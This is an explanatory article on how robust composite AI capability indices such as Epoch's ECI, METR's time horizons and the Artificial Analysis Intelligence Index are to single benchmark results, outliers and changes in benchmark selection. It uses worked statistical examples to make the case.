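# How robust composite measures of AI progress are to single results and outliers

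## What are composite indices of AI progress, and what would make one robust?

A composite index of AI progress combines the results of many separate tests into a single number for each AI model. Researchers and journalists use such indices to rank models, and plot the numbers against release dates to see how fast the field is moving. Forecasters then extend the line into the future.

Most of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. For example, a benchmark might consist of several hundred mathematics questions with known answers, or several dozen programming tasks that a test program checks automatically. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right.

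An index is robust if a modest change in its data or method, such as one wrong score or a slightly different set of benchmarks, would not alter the conclusions people draw from it.

### Why people combine benchmarks

A single benchmark can measure progress only over a short range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that a very bad model and a far worse one both score 0%, so their scores don't show which is better. The same problem occurs at 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is 25%, the score expected from guessing. A benchmark is saturated once the best models' scores cluster near the top, which tends to happen within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development.

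Test makers then write a harder test, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. The blog Second Thoughts described the result in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* as a chart full of short lines that nobody can join into a long one. No benchmark had questions easy enough to measure GPT-2, a 2019 model that barely managed a coherent paragraph, and also hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model that could write complex programs.

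Combining tests avoids the problem. If some models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how much harder the hard one is, and a statistician can place both tests on one scale. Combining tests also reduces the effect of any one test's quirks, though how much depends on the method used to combine them.

### Three indices and their units

Two of the best-known indices rely on the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and links ability to expected success. A model's expected score is near zero when its ability is far below a test's difficulty. The score climbs most steeply around 50%, where ability equals difficulty, and flattens out towards 100%. Gains near the top therefore take more added ability than their size suggests. Going from 98% to 99%, for example, takes about 1.7 times as much added ability as going from 50% to 60%.

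Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's overview of the index. It uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The calculation simultaneously estimates a capability for every model and a difficulty and a slope for every benchmark. The slope matters because benchmarks differ in how quickly scores rise with capability. In Epoch AI's example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML are equally difficult, but the expected score climbs from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

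The ECI scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Epoch regards the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes how informative this is, because the spacing comes from modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. Epoch also fits all the data jointly, so a model's score can shift slightly when new results for other models arrive.

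METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures AI progress in a familiar unit, time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs each model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results, which shows the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

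A model with a two-hour horizon can still fail at two-hour tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also does not measure how long the model works.

Horizons grow exponentially, so METR describes their growth with a doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months, which means growth by a factor of 3.3 a year. A doubling time of four months would mean a factor of eight. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues.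 Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite adds far longer and more open-ended tasks.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index, a weighted average. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations for version 5.0.1, in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general) that count for 25% each. One index point is roughly one percentage point of average score. The most heavily weighted evaluations count for 15% each, so scoring ten points higher on one of them adds 1.5 points to the total. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives an example from version 5.0 in which Mistral Large 4 has category scores of 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7, and a total of 26.0.

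Total scores from different versions of an index are not comparable. The Decoder reported that the top models reached at most 50 points on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 73 on the previous version. The scores fell because the tests had become harder.

These numbers should be reported with a range. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR gives a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR gets the interval from a bootstrap, which means it resamples the data at random many times, recomputes the horizon each time and keeps the middle 95% of the results. If researchers repeated the whole study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the true value. Epoch instead publishes 90% credible intervals, which have a 90% chance of containing the value, given the data and the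 assumptions of the statistical model. Both kinds of interval assume the method is sound, so neither widens to account for errors in a benchmark's answer key.

### From a test score to a forecast

An unusual test score can affect the model's index value, the trend across models and a forecast based on that trend. To see how much it affects each, suppose that five models came out a year apart and have index values of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The trend is 10 points a year, and extending it in a straight line gives 80 points three years after the newest model. Now suppose that a faulty grading program gives the newest model 20 points too many on one benchmark.

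- Test score. The score is 20 points too high. A robust score is one that a careful repeat of the test would reproduce. Grading faults break this condition, and so does heavy dependence on the harness, the software around the model that supplies tools and submits answers.
- Index value. If the benchmark counts for 15% of the index, the model's value rises from 50 to 53. An index value is robust when no single benchmark decides it, or decides which of two models ranks higher.
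- Trend. The ordinary least-squares line through the five models steepens from 10 to 10.6 points a year. A robust trend rate changes little when an analyst removes any one model or picks another start date.
- Forecast. The line now reaches 80 points about four months sooner. Whether that counts as robust depends on the decision at hand. Four months in three years would upset few plans, but the error grows the further ahead the forecast reaches.

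Weakness at one stage need not carry over to the next. METR has only a vague idea of GPT-2's time horizon, which might be half a second or three seconds. In the METR note, one of the original paper's main authors argues that this hardly matters, because the slope of the long-run trend is much the same either way. He thinks the slope was always the important estimate, not the exact horizon of any one model.

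### Outliers, leverage and influence

People often call any surprising data point an outlier and assume that it must be distorting the result. Statisticians separate three ideas here.

An outlier is a result far from what the rest of the data predict. Its cause may be an error, an unusual strength or a real advance. Leverage is a data point's potential to move a fitted line because of its date, and it is greatest for the earliest and latest points. Influence is how much an estimate actually changes when someone adds, removes or alters the point.

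In the five-model case, the newest model has high leverage from the start, but while its value is 50 it has no influence on the trend rate. It lies exactly on the line through the other four models, so removing it would leave the rate at 10. If the three surplus points go to the middle model instead, the trend rate does not change. The whole line moves up by 0.6 points, and the forecast date comes forward by about three weeks, rather than the four months that result when the same error is in the newest model's value.

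The newest models sit at the end of the trend line, where they can tilt it most, and they are often the hardest to measure. METR's error bars were historically about a factor of two in each direction, and they widened for Claude Opus 4.5 as METR's tasks began to saturate. A correction in March 2026 also affected recent models most. Fixing a modelling mistake cut their 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models (METR, 2026).

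### One strong result, four verdicts

The choice of formula can decide which model leads. Suppose model A scores 60 on all five benchmarks of an index, while model B scores 52 on four and 99 on the fifth. Model B leads if the index uses the mean (61.4 to 60), but model A leads if it uses the median (60 to 52).

| Way of combining the scores | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 61.4 | B |
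| Geometric mean | 60 | 59.1 | A |
| Median | 60 | 52 | A |
| Arithmetic mean without the fifth benchmark | 60 | 52 | A |

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by five, so B's 39-point lead over A on one test outweighs its eight-point deficit on each of the others. B needs more than 92 on the fifth benchmark to lead. The geometric mean multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, which favors even scores. B would then need more than 106 on the fifth benchmark, so no possible score would put it ahead. The median is the middle score, so B's 99 has the same effect as any other score above 52.

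The geometric mean damps high outliers but exaggerates low ones, so it is not always the safer choice. If a model scores 65 on four benchmarks and 5 on a fifth because its harness crashed, its arithmetic mean is 53, its geometric mean is about 39, and its median is still 65.

METR faces the same choice when several people have completed a task. It takes the geometric mean of their times, so that one very slow worker counts for less. Arithmetic means would be about 25% longer.

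None of these formulas can show why B scored 99. If the questions leaked into B's training data, it is sensible to rank A above B. But if B is superb at one kind of work, a buyer who needs that work should choose B whatever its index value. Epoch notes that highly specialised models may receive low ECI scores despite being very capable in their own field.

### Why an index should sometimes jump

An index that gave every model a score of 50 would pass any robustness check but would contain no information about the models. The median has a milder form of this problem. Model B could raise its score on a second benchmark from 52 to 99, making it nearly perfect on two of the five tests, and its median would still be 52. If real advances show up first on a few benchmarks, an index that strongly limits the effect of individual results will reflect those advances late.

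Delay is a problem because some people want these indices to give early warning. Ho and colleagues propose watching capability scores for the acceleration that might follow if AI systems took over AI research. In simulated data, they could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. Detection would take longer with any method that discounts surprising new models until others confirm them.

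When a surprising result first appears, a real acceleration and a statistical artifact can look identical, so an index maker has to accept either some false alarms or some delay in detecting real changes. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, twice the record set two months before, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could yet say whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. More results can settle such a question, especially results on harder tasks and from other developers' later models.

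A larger claim came in November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The whole interval is above 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the index's assumptions hold. METR questions those assumptions because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement, and because growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

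## How far can one benchmark result move a model's score?

One surprising benchmark result typically moves a model's ECI by a point or two. A perfect score or a zero can move it further, especially when the model has few other results. New results for other models can also move it.

### How scores become a capability estimate

The ECI starts from a formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it as:

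expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Capability here is the model's ECI. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Multiplying 4.6 by the slope gives 0.97, which the formula converts into an expected score of 72%. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so the same model should score 59% on it.

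The formula can also be used to calculate the capability implied by a model's score on one benchmark. The log-odds of a score is the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. Dividing the log-odds by the benchmark's slope and adding the benchmark's difficulty gives the model's implied capability. A score of 72% on ARC-AGI has log-odds of 0.94, so the implied capability is 145.4 + 0.94 / 0.21, or about 150.

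A model with ten results has ten implied capabilities, and they rarely agree. Epoch reconciles them with a beta distribution, which describes how actual scores between 0% and 100% scatter around the expected score. The scatter follows this rule:

standard deviation = 2 × noise × √(expected score × (1 − expected score))

Each benchmark has its own noise level. At a level of 0.1, scores typically differ by 10 percentage points from an expected score of 50%, but by only about 4 points from an expected score of 95%.

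Noise here includes both luck and any strength or weakness that a single capability number cannot express. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while several Claude models scored below their predictions on GeoBench, which uses images. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions explained about 71% of the variation between models on average, and the rest counts as noise.

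Epoch's software normally draws 4,000 complete sets of capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels. Sets that fit the scores well are drawn more often. A model's published ECI is its average capability over those draws, and its 90% credible interval leaves out the lowest 5% and highest 5% of the drawn capabilities. Epoch rescales every draw to keep its two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at their fixed values, so neither has an interval.

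Epoch includes a model in the calculation only if it has at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect. All of the model's scores then count, including the extreme ones. Epoch also clips scores to between 0.001 and 0.999, so a perfect score counts as 0.999.

### What gives a result its weight

For scores in the middle of the range, a result's weight is roughly:

information = slope² × expected score × (1 − expected score) / (4 × noise²)

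Information adds up across benchmarks. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the capability estimate, is one divided by the square root of that total.

A model at ECI 145.4 should score 50% on both ARC-AGI and WeirdML. Epoch's page does not list the benchmarks' noise levels, but if both are 0.1, the ARC-AGI result carries about seven times as much information. On its own, it would locate the model with a standard error of 1.9 ECI points, compared with 5.0 for WeirdML. ARC-AGI scores rise more steeply with capability, so a 10-point miss on ARC-AGI corresponds to a smaller capability gap than the same miss on WeirdML.

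This advantage of steep benchmarks shrinks as models approach the maximum score. A model at ECI 160 should score 96% on ARC-AGI, where the curve is nearly flat, and 76% on WeirdML, where the curve is still rising. At that point, ARC-AGI carries only about twice as much information as WeirdML.

Noise matters as much as slope, since doubling the noise cuts a result's weight to about a quarter. The index therefore gives less weight to benchmarks on which models often score unexpectedly high or low. But this doesn't protect against an isolated mistake on a reliable benchmark, because a result with a grading error still gets the full weight set by the benchmark's other results.

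### One surprise among ten benchmarks

Suppose a model has scored 72% on each of ten benchmarks, all with a slope of 0.21 and a noise level of 0.1. The information formula gives a standard error of 0.67 ECI points, so the 90% interval extends about 1.1 points either side of the estimate. The table shows how far the model's ECI moves if one of the ten scores changes and every difficulty, slope and noise level stays the same. It also covers a model with only five results, and the simpler least-squares method that Ho and colleagues used.

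| New score on one benchmark | ECI method, ten results | ECI method, five results | Least squares, ten results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (counts as 0.1%) | −3.6 | −7.1 | −1.6 |
| 95% | +0.9 | +1.8 | +0.6 |
| 99% | +1.6 | +3.2 | +0.7 |
| 100% (counts as 99.9%) | +2.6 | +5.1 | +0.7 |

With ten results, a score of 95% moves the estimate by less than the interval's margin of 1.1 points. A perfect score moves it by 2.6 points, more than twice that margin, and a zero moves it by more than three times the margin, because 0% is further from 72% than 100% is. Epoch AI puts recent progress at the frontier at 14 points a year, so 2.6 points equal about ten weeks of progress. According to Epoch AI, when the ECI launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 2.6 points would correspond to a time horizon about 40% longer.

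The five-result column describes a model that barely qualifies, with four scores in the middle range and one surprising score. Data this sparse are common. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models, or about seven per model, which puts the typical model between the two columns.

Epoch also publishes indices for fields such as mathematics and software engineering, which require only two benchmarks. If Epoch weights scores the same way there, a model with two scores of 72% would gain more than four points if one of them rose to 95%.

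### Why extreme scores pull so hard

Raising the surprising score from 95% to 100% nearly triples its effect because the beta distribution's scatter shrinks as the expected score approaches 100%. A score of 99.9% is almost impossible for a model expected to get 72%. It is plausible only if the expected score is also close to 100%, so the calculation raises the model's estimated capability until the result is less improbable.

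When all the benchmarks have the same difficulty, slope and noise, as in the example, the estimate depends only on the average log-odds of the scores. The log-odds are 0.9 for a score of 72%, 2.9 for 95% and 6.9 for 99.9%. Raising one score from 72% to a perfect score therefore has about the same effect as raising three scores from 72% to 95%.

Log-odds have no upper limit, so without clipping, a score of exactly 100% would push the model's estimated capability to infinity. Epoch prevents this by clipping scores at 99.9%, but the effect of a perfect score depends on that limit. Raising it to 99.99% would increase the effect from 2.6 points to 3.6.

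Small differences near the top can therefore matter more than they should. On a benchmark with 100 questions, a single question separates 99% from 100%, and in the example it is worth a full ECI point. If the answer key is wrong on that question, the point reflects the mistake. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an independent rebuild of the index, suggests giving each benchmark its own ceiling. A test with 5% faulty questions could then have a top score of 95%, and the calculation would not treat the missing 5% as a sign of extreme difficulty.

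In the full calculation, a surprising result changes the model's estimated capability somewhat less than in the example, because the calculation can also lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty or raise its noise level. If the noise level were 0.2 instead of 0.1, a score of 95% would add only 0.2 points and a perfect score would add 0.6. But one odd result will hardly change the noise level of a benchmark on which dozens of other models have scored as expected. These adjustments can be larger for new benchmarks with few scores.

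### What changed from the 2025 paper

Ho and colleagues used the same S-shaped curve but fitted it by least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. They added a small penalty on large parameter values to prevent extreme estimates. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. They required each model to have scores on at least four benchmarks, but didn't restrict how high or low those scores could be. Their error bars showed how far a model's capability could shift before the fit worsened by 5%, so they can't be read directly as probabilities, unlike the credible intervals that Epoch now publishes.

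Least squares treats a gain of five percentage points the same wherever it occurs. Raising one of ten scores from 95% to 100% raises the average by half a percentage point, which is why the last column of the table barely changes between those rows. The method also assumes the same noise for every benchmark, so a noisy benchmark affects the model's score as much as a reliable one with the same slope.

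Epoch's change of method therefore reduces the influence of benchmarks that often produce surprising scores, but increases the influence of scores close to 0% or 100%. Whether the second effect is an improvement depends on why a score is extreme. The difference between 98% and 99.9% may be real evidence of capability if a model has mastered a test, and least squares discards most of that evidence. But if the questions leaked into the training data, the new method magnifies the error.

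Statisticians often handle outliers with heavy-tailed distributions, which assume that extreme results sometimes occur by chance. With such a distribution, a result loses influence once it is far enough from the others. With a beta distribution, a result near either end of the scale gains influence as it gets farther from the others.

The independent rebuild, which also uses beta noise, may have this problem. Its final version predicted ranges that were too wide, with actual scores landing near the middle too often. A few very large misses could have caused this by inflating the noise levels, though other explanations are possible.

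### When several surprises have one cause

The ECI treats each benchmark result as separate evidence. If a developer trains a model heavily on programming, the model may beat expectations on every programming benchmark. Three scores of 95% among the ten would add 2.6 points, even though all three reflect the same skill. As an extreme case, Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight without adding any information.

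Skills do seem to vary in this way. The rebuild gave each model four abilities instead of one, including one for abstract puzzles and another for long, step-by-step tasks. It predicted scores that the researchers had left out far better than a version with a single ability did, so some of what the ECI records as noise is a difference in skills. Because the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-takers and benchmarks, they had to add assumptions to get the same four abilities from repeated runs. One was that new releases in a model family tend to improve on older ones.

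According to the rebuild's description of the ECI, the way Epoch selects scores also favours high outliers. Many models have several settings for how much effort they spend on a problem, and Epoch takes the best score on each benchmark. It therefore keeps a lucky high score but drops an unlucky low one if another setting did better. If four settings were equally good and each score had a random error of two percentage points, the best of the four would be about two points too high on average.

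### Why old scores change

A new model can change older models' scores by changing the estimates of the benchmarks' slopes and difficulties. Suppose that a hard new benchmark seems to have a slope of 0.21, and that a model at ECI 150 has scored 5% on it. These figures imply a difficulty of 164, so another model that scored 20% has an implied capability of 157.4.

Suppose a new model then scores 60%, and its other results place it at 160. The benchmark can account for both the 5% and 60% scores only if it is steeper and easier than it seemed, with a slope of about 0.33 and a difficulty of about 159. The rival's 20% now implies a capability of only 154.7. If this is one of ten equally weighted results, the rival's ECI falls by about 0.3 points, even though its own scores haven't changed.

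Corrections of this kind are likely for hard benchmarks. Ho and colleagues thought they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models had done well on them yet. Nearly all the scores lay on the flat bottom of the curve, and such scores provide little evidence of where the steep part begins.

Published scores shift between editions. OpenAI's o1 had an ECI of 142.3 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 142.7 in Epoch's table of early September 2026. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 154.0 to 153.1 between the same editions. In June 2026 ProPakistani, a news site, reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September they had risen to 162.5 and 161.7.

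Random variation in the sampling is too small to explain these shifts. Epoch's convergence standards keep it below 0.1 points for o1. New results for these models and changes in method may each account for part of the movement. All four shifts are small compared with the intervals. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's score moved by 0.9 points, and its September interval is almost four points wide.

New results for an anchor model have a wider effect. If new tests raised GPT-5's estimated capability by one point relative to every other model, Epoch's rescaling would shrink all distances from Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about 5%, because GPT-5 has to stay at 150. A model at 160 would drop to 158.6. Comparisons between rates of progress would still hold, since every gap shrinks in the same proportion.

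### Why the highest scores are the least certain

A model whose capability exceeds the difficulty of nearly every benchmark may score above 90% on most of them. These scores are consistent with a wide range of high capabilities. If the model in the ten-benchmark example had an expected score of 97% on every benchmark instead of 72%, its standard error would roughly double. Most of the useful evidence about such a model would have to come from a few very hard benchmarks, whose difficulties are uncertain because so few models have done well on them. If the model scored between 10% and 90% on fewer than four benchmarks, it would get no ECI.

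Epoch's September 2026 table shows the difference. It lists these scores for several leading models and, for comparison, GLM-5.1, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai:

| Model | ECI | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 150.9 | 149.3–152.0 |

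The leading models' intervals are about six points wide, more than twice as wide as GLM-5.1's. Part of this difference arises because GLM-5.1 scores close to GPT-5, one of the scale's anchors, so errors in the scale barely affect it. The effect of those errors grows for models further above GPT-5.

Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point. If the errors in the two scores were independent, there would be only about a 60% chance that Claude Fable 5 was the more capable model. The errors are not fully independent, because misjudging a benchmark's difficulty can shift both scores in the same direction. The gap between two similar models may therefore be more certain than either score.

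Some intervals are also lopsided. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper end is 3.4 points above the estimate and the lower end is 2.3 points below it. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is an extreme case, with an ECI of 143.8 and an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. Based on these data, there is a one-in-twenty chance that the model is more than 14 points stronger than its published score indicates. A couple of informative new results could move such a model's score much further than the examples above suggest.

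Top scores have since risen well above those in the September table. In mid-November 2026, the blogger thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gave an ECI of 173.4 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 169.8 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in second place. If their intervals are about as wide as those of the September leaders and the errors are independent, there is about a 90% probability that Fable 5.2 is ahead. Its exact score is less certain than its lead. Fable 5.2 is further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the one-point revision to GPT-5 described earlier would lower Fable 5.2's score by about two points.

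## How much depends on which benchmarks are included and how they are run?

An index maker can move a model's score by ten points or more just by changing the tests. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 63 points on version 4.1.1, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A month later, it scored 51 on version 4.3. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, reportedly went from 61 to 53. Artificial Analysis had replaced several tests and reweighted most of the others, while the models stayed the same.

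### Three versions of one index

This table shows how much each test counts towards the weighted average, in percent, for three versions from the second half of 2026.

| Evaluation | Subject | v4.1.1 | v4.3 | v5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Tasks from 44 occupations | 20 | 10 | – |
| AA-Briefcase | Multi-week office projects | – | 15 | 15 |
| τ³-Banking | Banking service | 14 | – | – |
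| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | – | 5 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 16 (v2.1) | 10 (v4.0) | 10 (v4.0) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source code | – | – | 15 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 8 | 10 | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Command-line science tasks | – | – | 15 |
| CritPt | Physics reasoning | 6 | 10 | 10 (v2, hard subset) |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 6 | – | – |
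| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 12 | 10 | 10 (Diamond) |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual knowledge | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Avoiding false answers | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| GDP.pdf | Long documents | – | 10 | 5 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 6 | 5 | – |

Only AA-Omniscience appears in all three versions in much the same form, and it never counts for more than 15%.

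As with version 4.0, scores fell because the new tests were harder. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had saturated it, and added GDP.pdf, where an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion. Astra met every criterion on 31% of its attempts. If 10% of the index's weight moves from a test where a model scores 90% to one where it scores 31%, the model's index value falls by 5.9 points.

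Models' scores fell by different amounts between versions, so readers can't correct for the change by adding back a fixed number of points. Opus 5 lost 12 points, while Claude Fable 5 lost about 10, from the 60 that Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it on version 4.1 to 50 on version 4.3. If the reported 61 for Astra is right, Astra went from two points behind Opus 5 to two points ahead.

Astra's lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, also grew with each version of the index. At launch the two scored about the same, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. Version 4.2 put Astra four points ahead, and version 4.3 put it six points ahead. All this happened in early September.

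Two results account for about two-thirds of Astra's six-point lead over Sol, based on the scores in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Astra's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 51%, against 92% for Sol, which adds about two points at a weight of 5%. Astra also scored 19 percentage points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which adds nearly two more. Artificial Analysis had only just added one of these two tests.

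Changing the grader can matter too. For version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis kept the weights but replaced the AI models that grade answers on three tests, and updated τ³-Banking. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. For comparison, Opus 5 was only two points behind the leaders on version 4.3.

Artificial Analysis applies each new version of its index to all its published scores, so scores within a version can be compared. To continue a series across versions, an index maker can score a set of models on both the old and new versions and publish how much each model's score changed. If the changes are nearly equal, the new version has mostly shifted the scale. If they vary widely, the old ranking depended on the mix of tests.

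### How easily the leader changes

Small changes to which benchmarks are included tend to leave most of a ranking intact but reorder the top. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a leaderboard built from six benchmarks. Removing one of them, MMLU-Pro, left the overall ranking much the same, and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. But the leader fell to fourth, even though another of the six benchmarks ranked models almost exactly as MMLU-Pro did.

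*BenchScope* also reports 10,000 trials with random weights for the six benchmarks. The leader changed in 38% of them, and 23 models came first at least once. With milder changes to the weights, the leader changed in 19% of trials. The choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the weights did.

The choice of questions within a benchmark has a similar effect. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored models on questions that showed little sign of favouring particular model families. Among pairs of models from different families that had originally scored within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% swapped places on four of the five benchmarks. That was 17 to 29 percentage points more than with comparable random selections of questions. On the fifth benchmark, swaps were not reliably more common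 than with random selections. The overall rankings stayed similar on all five.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes a broader test, in which researchers repeatedly built 1,000-question exams in four ways. A model's rank differed significantly between two ways of choosing questions in just over half of the comparisons. A lead of a point or less therefore means little unless it holds with a different selection of questions.

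### Does one number fit the data?

Changing the benchmarks should affect the ECI less than it would a weighted average. When Epoch adds a hard benchmark, the calculation rates it as difficult, so low scores on it need not lower a model's ECI. This has let Epoch expand its list from 39 benchmarks to the 59 in *Included benchmarks* while keeping the same two anchor models. But the method assumes that all the benchmarks measure one underlying capability.

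Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines that assumption with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the rest, and so on. The first component captured about half the variation and gave all the benchmarks positive weights of similar size, as one would expect if it reflected general capability.

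The second component was only about as large as one might find in random data. It gave positive weights to benchmarks in which models use a computer to carry out tasks, and negative weights to some tests of vision and advanced mathematics. It was called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models. The five lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI.

These data had many gaps. The analysis used only models with at least eight scores and filled in each missing score from the five most similar models. Filling in scores this way probably made the data look more one-dimensional than they are, because it gave models the same strengths as the models they resembled.

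Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank models identically. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones. But as Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks that cover a long period agree more than they would if only current models were compared. A composite score is therefore better at tracking progress over several years than at distinguishing between models released around the same time.

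The first component might also reflect something other than capability. Kearns (2025) argued in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in OpenLLM Leaderboard results was largely a stand-in for model size. Averaging over tasks also hides differences. In data on 16 AI systems in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the first component explained 67% of the variation across benchmarks but only 32% across individual tasks.

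Epoch's analysis doesn't establish why a single component dominates. One ability may drive performance on very different tasks, or the abilities may be separate and developers may improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, but the index would be less trustworthy in the second, because it could keep rising while skills that nobody measures or trains didn't improve. Epoch treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the second explanation.

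### What happens to a specialist

Suppose a model performs like a typical 160-point model on programming and like a typical 150-point model on everything else. It has results on ten benchmarks, three of them in programming. All ten have the same difficulty and slope as ARC-AGI, and their noise levels are equal. The model scores about 96% on the programming benchmarks and 72% on the others.

The model's ECI is 153, which implies a score of 83% on every benchmark. That is about 11 points too high for seven of them and slightly more than 11 points too low for the other three. The model is an outlier on all ten benchmarks, although none of the scores contains an error. If five of the ten benchmarks were in programming, its ECI would be 155. If the programming results came first, its ECI would start too high and fall as the other results arrived.

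Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a way to show such differences. Epoch keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general ECI but recalculates each model's capability from its results in one field. A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical 160-point model, but less well than that model elsewhere.

These indices use the older least-squares method, so extreme scores affect them less than they affect the general ECI. For a model with two scores of 72% on benchmarks as steep as ARC-AGI, raising one score to 95% adds about three points to its domain score, compared with nearly five under the general method.

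Epoch computes the intervals with a bootstrap. For each of about 1,000 plausible sets of benchmark difficulties and slopes, it draws ten random resamples of the model's results in the field, in which some results appear more than once and others not at all. This gives about 10,000 capability estimates, and Epoch reports the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

Resampling works poorly when a model has very few results. If it has only two, the minimum, and both happen to imply the same capability, resampling them adds no width to the interval. The interval then reflects only the uncertainty about the benchmarks, even though two results can easily agree by luck.

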